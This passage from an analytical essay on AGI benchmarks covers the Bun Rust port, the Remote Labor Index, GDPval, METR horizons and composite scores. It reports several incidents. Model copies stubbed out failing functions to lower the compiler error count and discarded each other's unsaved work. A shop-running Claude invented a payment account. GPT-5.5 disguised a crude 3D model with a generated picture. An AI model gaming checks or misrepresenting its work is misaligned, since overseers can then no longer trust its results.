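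Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others received only the result and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first complete draft didn't work. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then fixed the failures in Bun's existing tests until the code passed all of them on six platforms. Sumner checked that no tests had been skipped or deleted.

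Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story, and the comparison with three engineers is his own guess. But the result is real. Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026) found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that had not yet been officially released.

A defender of accuracy targets could say that high coding scores predicted this. The project also weakens the argument from bottlenecks, because models did most of the reviewing as well as the writing, and no human team could have read a million new lines in 11 days.

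Sumner's part was still considerable. He chose the language, decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and spent about three hours working out with the model how to turn Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, copies of the model disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This would have reduced the error count, but Bun would not have worked. He noticed and added a rule for the reviewing copies to enforce.

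The job was also unusually well specified. The old program defined what the new one should do in nearly every situation, and the test suite made more than a million checks. The model could try repeatedly and find out each time whether it had succeeded, much as in a best-of-many score on APPS, but it could also read Bun's tests. The tests missed 19 new faults that had to be fixed later, though a human team would surely have introduced some too.

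The port is therefore strong evidence that a model can complete a very large programming job when people can state exactly what counts as success, but weaker evidence that it can make the decisions that come before such a job. To test that, Sumner would have had to give the model his list of crashes and let it work out that Bun needed a different language.

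## Tests of remote work and long tasks

Most jobs are less clearly specified than the port of Bun. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the term "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It refers to a system that could take over a computer-based job with no more supervision than a human employee needs.

This standard is narrower than AGI, since it covers only jobs that people already do at a computer. It is still a useful check, because a system that can't hold an ordinary remote job can't do every intellectual task a human can. If models that meet the exam and coding targets fail at remote work, those targets produce false positives.

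### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on work that people had already done for money. The researchers bought most of the index's 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. Each project contains a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

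The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and video production. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes several of the public projects. In one, a freelancer took 60 hours to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, took 30 hours.

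An agent receives the brief and the files and delivers its work once. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's version, taking about 11 minutes each. They decide by majority whether the agent's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5%. Graders found 36% of all submissions incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or otherwise unusable files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts. They also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. The six that Manus passed had cost $1,720 in total, about 1.2% of the $143,991 cost of the whole set.

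Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Result published by | System | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
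| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

(The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, a first figure based on 218 of the 240 projects.)

The top two models differ by only one project, so their order is not informative. With 240 projects, a score near 21% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The rise since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

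The same models do far better on coding and knowledge tests. In rankings published by Scale Labs, a research arm of Scale AI, Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% of the tasks in the second version of SWE-Bench Pro but passes 17.9% of the freelance projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra answered 96.0% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Astra fails about four in five of the freelance projects. If a drop-in remote worker were defined as a model that scores 90% on a coding or science test, both models would wrongly qualify. These results are weaker evidence about programmers' jobs, because the index leaves out back-end programming.

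The grading deserves some caution too. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, which sounds very reliable. But nearly every submission failed, so agreement was easy. Two graders who each failed 97% of the submissions at random would agree

0.97² + 0.03² = 94%

of the time. The figure therefore gives little information about how well graders handle close cases, which were rare in 2025 and are now common. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

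### Why scores on GDPval are much higher

At about the same time, OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which models looked nearly as good as professionals. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time.

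By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied another 14%, for a combined score of 74%. With the same share of ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 57%, because it would win half of the remaining 86%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore better than parity on these tasks, while the best automation rate on freelance projects at the time was 4%.

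Brand and Burnham also examined a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Comparing all three helps narrow down the reasons for the gap.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Mostly completed freelance projects | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them and made them hard for models |
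| Typical output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | People compare it with a professional's work | An AI checks it against a list of facts |
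| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The freelance projects are bigger, but size probably affects scores less than the kind of work does. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and only the middle score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

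Graders had to be able to judge each freelance project by looking or listening, so the index included more multimedia work. Models have been weaker at images, sound and 3D software than at text. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking requires opening the result and moving around in it. By contrast, a model can check written work, such as a price quote for medical equipment, by reading it.

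GDPval and the freelance index both give the model all the information it needs and nothing else, so the supplied context can't explain the gap between their scores. It does limit what either score implies about a job, because people at work often have to find out what the task is, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that models did worse when given less context. Scale Labs tests part of this ability separately with HiL-Bench, which measures whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. The best model scored 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

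The grading rule may account for some of the difference. GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, and two human experts agreed on the choice 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and treat all disagreement as random error, each grader picks the worse piece about 18% of the time:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71, so e ≈ 0.18.

A model whose work was slightly worse every time would then still score about 18%. On the freelance index, a majority of three graders must accept the work, so random errors are less likely to raise a weak model's score. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of random errors, because some of the disagreement in GDPval must reflect differences of taste. Measuring the effect properly would require grading the same work under both rules.

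### METR's time horizon

METR has tried to measure long tasks more directly. Its time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task, in the time that skilled humans need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains the method:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person.
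2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

In symbols, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of one hour does not mean that the model works for an hour. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, even if it finishes in five minutes.

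A worker who fails half of her tasks would soon lose her job, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. On the same curve the model would succeed at 20% of four-hour tasks, and 99% reliability would be possible only on tasks of about

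60 minutes / 99 ≈ 36 seconds.

The last figure is an extrapolation, and a few badly written tasks could distort it. But the choice of success rate matters a great deal. Under a definition that required a one-hour horizon, this model would have passed at a 50% success rate and clearly failed at 80%.

METR's values for 2026 are unstable because its tasks are now nearly too easy for the models. To find the 50% point, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. A correction to its statistical model in March then lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", and it regards anything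 above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon should be steadier because it falls among shorter tasks.

If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 170 hours, a month of full-time work, but a horizon that long in software would not establish that a system could do the furniture company's books for a month. Expecting the drop-in remote worker at that point assumes that longer tasks are harder in every kind of work. The Center for AI Safety tried to apply time horizons to the freelance projects and found that the measure fitted them badly. The models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

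### How small errors add up

At 99% accuracy per step, a system had an 82% chance of closing the bookkeeper's accounts without an error. Over 100 independent steps, the chance falls to

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To finish 80% of 100-step tasks, a system would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, which allows one error in roughly 450 steps. On a benchmark of single questions, it would score less than one point above a system that is right 99% of the time, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish the two.

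The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant chance of failure per minute could explain much of METR's data. On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's 15. The model does less well on long tasks, predicting that Claude would complete 6% of four-hour tasks, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

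The agents may have corrected some of their errors. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and some four-hour tasks may be easy for a model throughout while others are impossible from the start. Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic, because a model whose errors are concentrated in a few tasks completes more of the others perfectly.

Error correction changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose that a system makes an error with probability e at each of n steps, and that it notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm. Its chance of success is then

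(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

The table gives the results when e is 1%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. People manage long projects this way despite frequent mistakes. The 37% figure is therefore a reason to test whether AI systems notice their errors, but not a reason to think that they can never do long tasks.

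So far the evidence on that is mixed. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, for example by converting files to images and looking at them. The share of runs in which it inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and a fault that had put black squares in more than half of its PDF files disappeared. But its win rate rose by only five percentage points, and 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%.

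The Center for AI Safety went further and had a second agent criticize each freelance project and send it back for revision. This improved the results. But the center also built an automated judge, a similar job, and compared its verdicts with those of human graders. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every project that people did, at least

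(17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9 = 65%

of the projects it accepted were ones that people had rejected. In one of them, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture to go with it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the model. An AI critic tends to be weak at the same software as the AI worker, so it misses the errors that most need correcting.

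The formula also assumes that errors are reversible. A bookkeeper who pays a fraudulent invoice and notices the mistake the next day may not be able to recover the money.

### A shop and a research laboratory

Benchmarks end when the agent hands in its work, so they don't test whether it can handle the consequences of its earlier decisions, as a worker must. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tested this in 2025 by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over the office messaging system and kept notes on its finances. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

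Anthropic's own account, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop lost money. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it started offering them again within days.

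None of these decisions was difficult. Almost any model of the time could have explained why a shop shouldn't give nearly all its customers a discount. But Claude failed to act on that knowledge from one day to the next, a failure that neither an exam nor a single coding task would reveal.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including records of what each item had cost. Claude also had to look up prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic also added an AI manager, but it approved generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The shop improved mainly because people had worked out what was going wrong and designed procedures to prevent it. The trial used 2025 models, and the customers enjoyed trying to trick them, so it illustrates the problem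 better than it measures current systems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human labour. An AI classifier estimated how often the agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. The estimated success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

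So a success rate on these tasks partly measures the people supervising the agents. A researcher might intervene to help an agent that is stuck, or only because she has changed her mind, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Human interns also ask for help, and without a comparable figure for them we can't tell how far the agents fall short of the drop-in standard. But OpenAI says the agents still need "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks, which suggests that many of the interventions were necessary.

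### Ability, harness or slow adoption

People who accept all these results can still disagree about their cause. The models may lack the ability, the harness may prevent them from using it, or firms may be slow to give them work they could already do.

Poor harnesses lowered the first scores on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests gave agents one hour per project and little of the software a freelancer would use. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one, and a second agent that criticized their work. The spending limit had been $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but had risen to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the improvement in scores since 2025 must come from these changes.

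The models improved as well. In July, Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% in much the same harness, though Fable 5 had three times the budget. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed only about 4%, even with earlier improvements to the harness, including a longer time limit. The published scores don't include an older model in the newest harness, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the harness.

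Lack of ability still seems to explain most of the remaining failures on the index. The Center for AI Safety displayed three of Fable 5's projects and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work. One was an engagement ring that looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. A better harness might have made the model look again, but the model would still have had to recognize what was wrong with the prongs and know how to fix them.

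Whether the harness should count in a system's favour depends on who has to build it. An employer can treat the harness as part of the system if the same one works for bookkeeping, animation and legal research. If engineers have to study the system's mistakes and write procedures for each job, as happened at Anthropic's shop, the system is not a drop-in worker, though it may still be worth buying.

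Slow adoption can't explain low scores on these benchmarks, because a model can be tested without any firm adopting it. It may explain why jobs change more slowly than the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change their rules and habits. For this reason, they prefer to test models directly. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, but people can use a chatbot at home without reorganizing a firm.

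OpenAI's research organization has few of the usual barriers to using AI. Its staff understand the tools, and the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day. Even so, agents there needed frequent intervention on longer tasks. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is consistent with clients hiring people to work with AI rather than replacing them. But the projects that AI replaced most completely may never have appeared on Upwork.

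### A work test as a threshold

Work tests are better proxies for AGI than exams are, at least for now. They check whether an AI can combine the parts of a task into something usable, and developers cannot train on the 230 freelance projects that remain private. Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general skills that it could apply to new jobs. By contrast, the calculator replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved on to.

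The condition about overfitting matters because OpenAI attributes part of Astra's progress to "targeted training for professional environments". Such training is sensible for a company whose customers want spreadsheets and presentations, but a higher score may reflect practice at those kinds of work, as it could with the model car.

Other problems would arise if a forecasting question set a threshold of, say, 90% on the Remote Labor Index:

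- Nobody knows what a human would score. The index doesn't report how often a second freelancer's work would pass. If freelance graders were as strict as the maintainers in METR's patch study, who accepted 68% of the human work, 90% would be well above the professional standard.
- As with MMLU, no individual could reach the threshold, because nobody can do all 23 kinds of work.
- The index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system could pass every project and still do worse than people at the work they left out.
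- Human grading is expensive. If the organizers replaced it with something like the center's automated judge, a system could appear to reach the threshold long before its work was good enough.

Reaching 90% would still be a major event. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to change office work much as coding agents changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. They do not think these scores would show that a system could take over a person's whole job, because in the benchmarks the agent receives each task complete and delivers its work only once.

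A more direct test of a drop-in remote worker would place the system in real jobs for several months, under managers who also supervise new human employees. It would record how much help the system and the new employees each needed, and how many of their mistakes nobody caught in time. The furniture company could try this with its bookkeeping. But the trial would be slow and hard to repeat, and the result would depend on the managers' judgement.

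## Scores that combine many tests

A trial in real jobs would also test a system in only one job at a time. A cheaper way to improve on single-test thresholds is to test many separate abilities and combine the results into one score. A chess machine would score badly because it would get no points for reading, hearing or remembering. Choosing the right abilities and a sensible rule for combining them is difficult.

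### The ten-part AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. This standard is lower than "any intellectual task a human can do", since no single adult can do every such task. It also avoids a fault of the MMLU target, which requires one system to match top candidates from dozens of professions.

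Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of these psychologists, arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for AI and gave each 10% of the total score, so that 100% means AGI.

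| Part (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
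| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Think of as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

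A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which the original GPT-4 could not do. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics and writing.

GPT-5's scores are also uneven within the parts. In reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for spotting patterns, and none for adaptation. The framework's example of an adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker has to work out the rule after being told only whether each choice was right. In working memory, GPT-5 earned full marks for text, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound. It also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One of the test questions for hallucinations is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that he never fought.

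The zero for storing memories matters most for remote work. In one of the sample tasks, a system must format a balance sheet to match a new standard that the user discussed with it earlier in the week. The furniture company's bookkeeper does this kind of work all the time, and Barnett's four criteria don't test it.

Developers already work around the problem by putting earlier conversations or whole collections of documents into the model's input, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that very long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated information.

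That may well be true of the models they tested, but a definition based on what a system can do shouldn't depend on how the system does it. An accountant with a poor memory who writes everything down can still do the accounts. If a model with a good filing system reliably followed last week's instructions, it would be odd to give it no credit.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they let testers use the best tests available. This meets Morris and colleagues' condition that testers keep adding to a broad suite, and it makes memorized answers less useful. But it also means that two careful graders can score the same system differently, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will publish their own estimates.

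They also state that the score is not "a direct predictor of automation". It measures basic mental abilities, not the know-how employers pay for. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The weights support this caution. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat, and the sample planning task is to fit a trip to three cities into 14 days. Programming is not among the ten parts, so work like the port of Bun to Rust would not directly add to a model's score.

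### Scores and forecasts since 2025

Published scores for 2026 models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so any increase in the total would have to come from the other eight parts, especially memory.

Some forecasters have nevertheless used the score as a threshold. Khoja and Hiscott argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that closing the remaining gaps will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

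Traders on Manifold were more doubtful. An undated copy of the market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* showed about a 30% chance for the end of 2028. Part of the difference may come from the market's extra conditions, which require that customers can use the system and that either the definition's authors or a credible third party announce its score within six months of its release. As with the two Metaculus questions, the result may therefore depend on expert judgement as well as the score.

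### What an average can hide

An AGI Score is an arithmetic mean of the ten parts, so a very good result on one part can make up for a very bad one on another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general while completely lacking an essential ability. He proposes using the generalized mean instead, which for scores s₁ to sₙ is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

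The exponent p controls how much high scores can compensate for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls further, the result moves toward the lowest score.

Consider a system that scores 100 on nine parts and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90,

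and its geometric mean is

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

A system could earn a 90% AGI Score by scoring 90% on every part, but it could also earn that score with no ability to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system without memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The geometric mean has its own serious fault, which appears when we apply it to GPT-5's profile and change only the score for storing memories.

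| Profile | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as tested, 0% for storing memories | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| The same with 1% for storing memories | 57% | 50% | 39% |
| The same with 30% for storing memories | 60% | 57% | 54% |

If the memory score rises from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean rises from 0% to 39%, although a system with 1% of a normal memory would be hardly more useful than one with none. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a grader gives the system 0% or 1% for memory.

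Fourati partly avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. He used an earlier profile with a total of 58%. The result depends on the number he chose, and one a thousand times smaller would have given about 8%.

His preferred measure averages the generalized mean over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. With a true zero, the mean is 0 whenever p is 0 or less, so the imaginary system with nine perfect parts would score

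½ ∫₀¹ 100 × 0.9^(1/p) dp ≈ 36.

Whether 36% is a fairer description of that system than 90% depends on which part is missing. Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-5's 24% on his measure is closer to those results than 58% is. This is weak support, because a test's designers decide how hard it is, so there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to match.

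The choice of mean also matters less than it seems for a threshold close to 100%. If AGI requires a score of exactly 100%, every version of the mean gives the same verdict, because only a perfect profile can average 100%. Below that, gaps can get through under either rule. Suppose a system earns every point except the four for avoiding hallucinations. Its AGI Score is 96%, which satisfies the Manifold market. Its geometric mean is

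(100⁹ × 60)^(1/10) ≈ 95.02,

which also just exceeds 95%. A bookkeeping system that constantly invented invoices could therefore count as AGI on either calculation. The stricter mean doesn't catch the problem because the zero is inside one of the ten parts, where the points for fluency offset it.

Fourati also tries applying the geometric mean within the parts. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score falls from 60% to about 1%, mainly because it scored zero on phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. If we apply the same rule to people and count zeros as exactly zero, a deaf professor or an adult who can't tell which of two notes is higher gets 0% for hearing and therefore 0% overall. These absurd false negatives arise because the rule treats every ability as essential. An ordinary average has the opposite problem, since it treats no ability as essential.

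It would be better to set a minimum for each essential ability, as *The Geometry of Benchmarks* does for families of tests. People would have to decide which abilities are essential, because no formula can. For an office worker, the list would surely include storing memories and avoiding invented facts, but not musical judgement.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

Some researchers defend benchmarks on statistical grounds. If scores on very different tests are correlated, they may all reflect one underlying ability, which a handful of tests could measure. The psychologist Charles Spearman made this argument about people in 1904. He noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a common cause, which he called g, for general intelligence.

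Factor analysis is the method for finding such a cause. Imagine a class that takes exams in five subjects. If the students who do well in history also tend to do well in chemistry, and the same is true of every other pair of subjects, then one number per student can predict much of each student's results. In the simplest version, student i's standardized mark on exam j is

zᵢⱼ = λⱼGᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where Gᵢ is the student's level on the common factor, λⱼ is how strongly the exam depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the mark. Nobody observes G directly. The analyst works backwards from the correlations. If history has a λ of 0.9, chemistry has a λ of 0.8 and the remaining influences are unrelated, the marks in the two subjects should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

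Many studies use a similar method called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the marks that captures the most variation between students. This sum would capture about 20% of the variation if the five exams were unrelated, and 100% if they ranked and spaced the students identically. For human intelligence tests, the figure is typically 40–60%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this method to AI, treating language models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. It covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores are missing because companies rarely run every test. Eight of the benchmarks had enough data to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

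For his main analysis, Krakauer used the 19 models that had results on five tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond. One component captured 90% of the variation in scores. Much of this could be because later models are better at nearly everything, so he also removed each test's average improvement over time and compared models released within about a year or less of one another.

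| Models compared | Number of models | Variation that one component captures |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The common factor still appears in both checks, which is good evidence that it doesn't come only from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer also shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, and the shuffled data almost never produced a component this strong. Ilić and Gignac, whose earlier study he cites, found a figure of 66% across 591 models. They described what the models have in common as achievement rather than intelligence.

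The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. He attributes the drop from 92% to 77% to specialization, as companies stopped all taking the same approach of building ever larger models. But each period includes only seven models. By 2024 the best models were also approaching the maximum score on some of these tests, and as the real differences between models shrink, chance accounts for more of the remaining variation. A further drop to 64% after September 2024 is based on only four models and four tests. Krakauer treats it as a description and finds no statistical confirmation of a second factor.

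He also subtracted the common factor and examined what remained. Most of the correlations between tests then became negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, subtracting the factor produces most of this effect automatically. It leaves roughly how far each result lies above or below the model's own average, and those differences must add up to about zero. With five tests that depend about equally on the factor, the average correlation should be close to

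−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

even if there are no real trade-offs. The pattern of the individual correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still went together after the subtraction, as did school mathematics and short programs. This fits the idea that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures.

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies have found different numbers of factors (one, two or three), mainly because they examined different models and used benchmarks that cover too little of what systems might be asked to do.

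### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, uses these correlations to put models on a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number for general capability and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its usual form, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the curves fit the published results as well as possible.

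Psychologists developed this method, called item response theory, for exams in which different students answer different questions. It does not require every model to take every test, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though MMLU no longer separates the best systems. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explainer of the method, reports that Anthropic has its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

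Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162 (90% interval: 159 to 166). The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

The evidence for combining many tests into one score is fairly strong. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These are rank correlations, so they measure how similarly two tests rank models. Epoch AI cautions that including models released over several years makes the correlations look stronger, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

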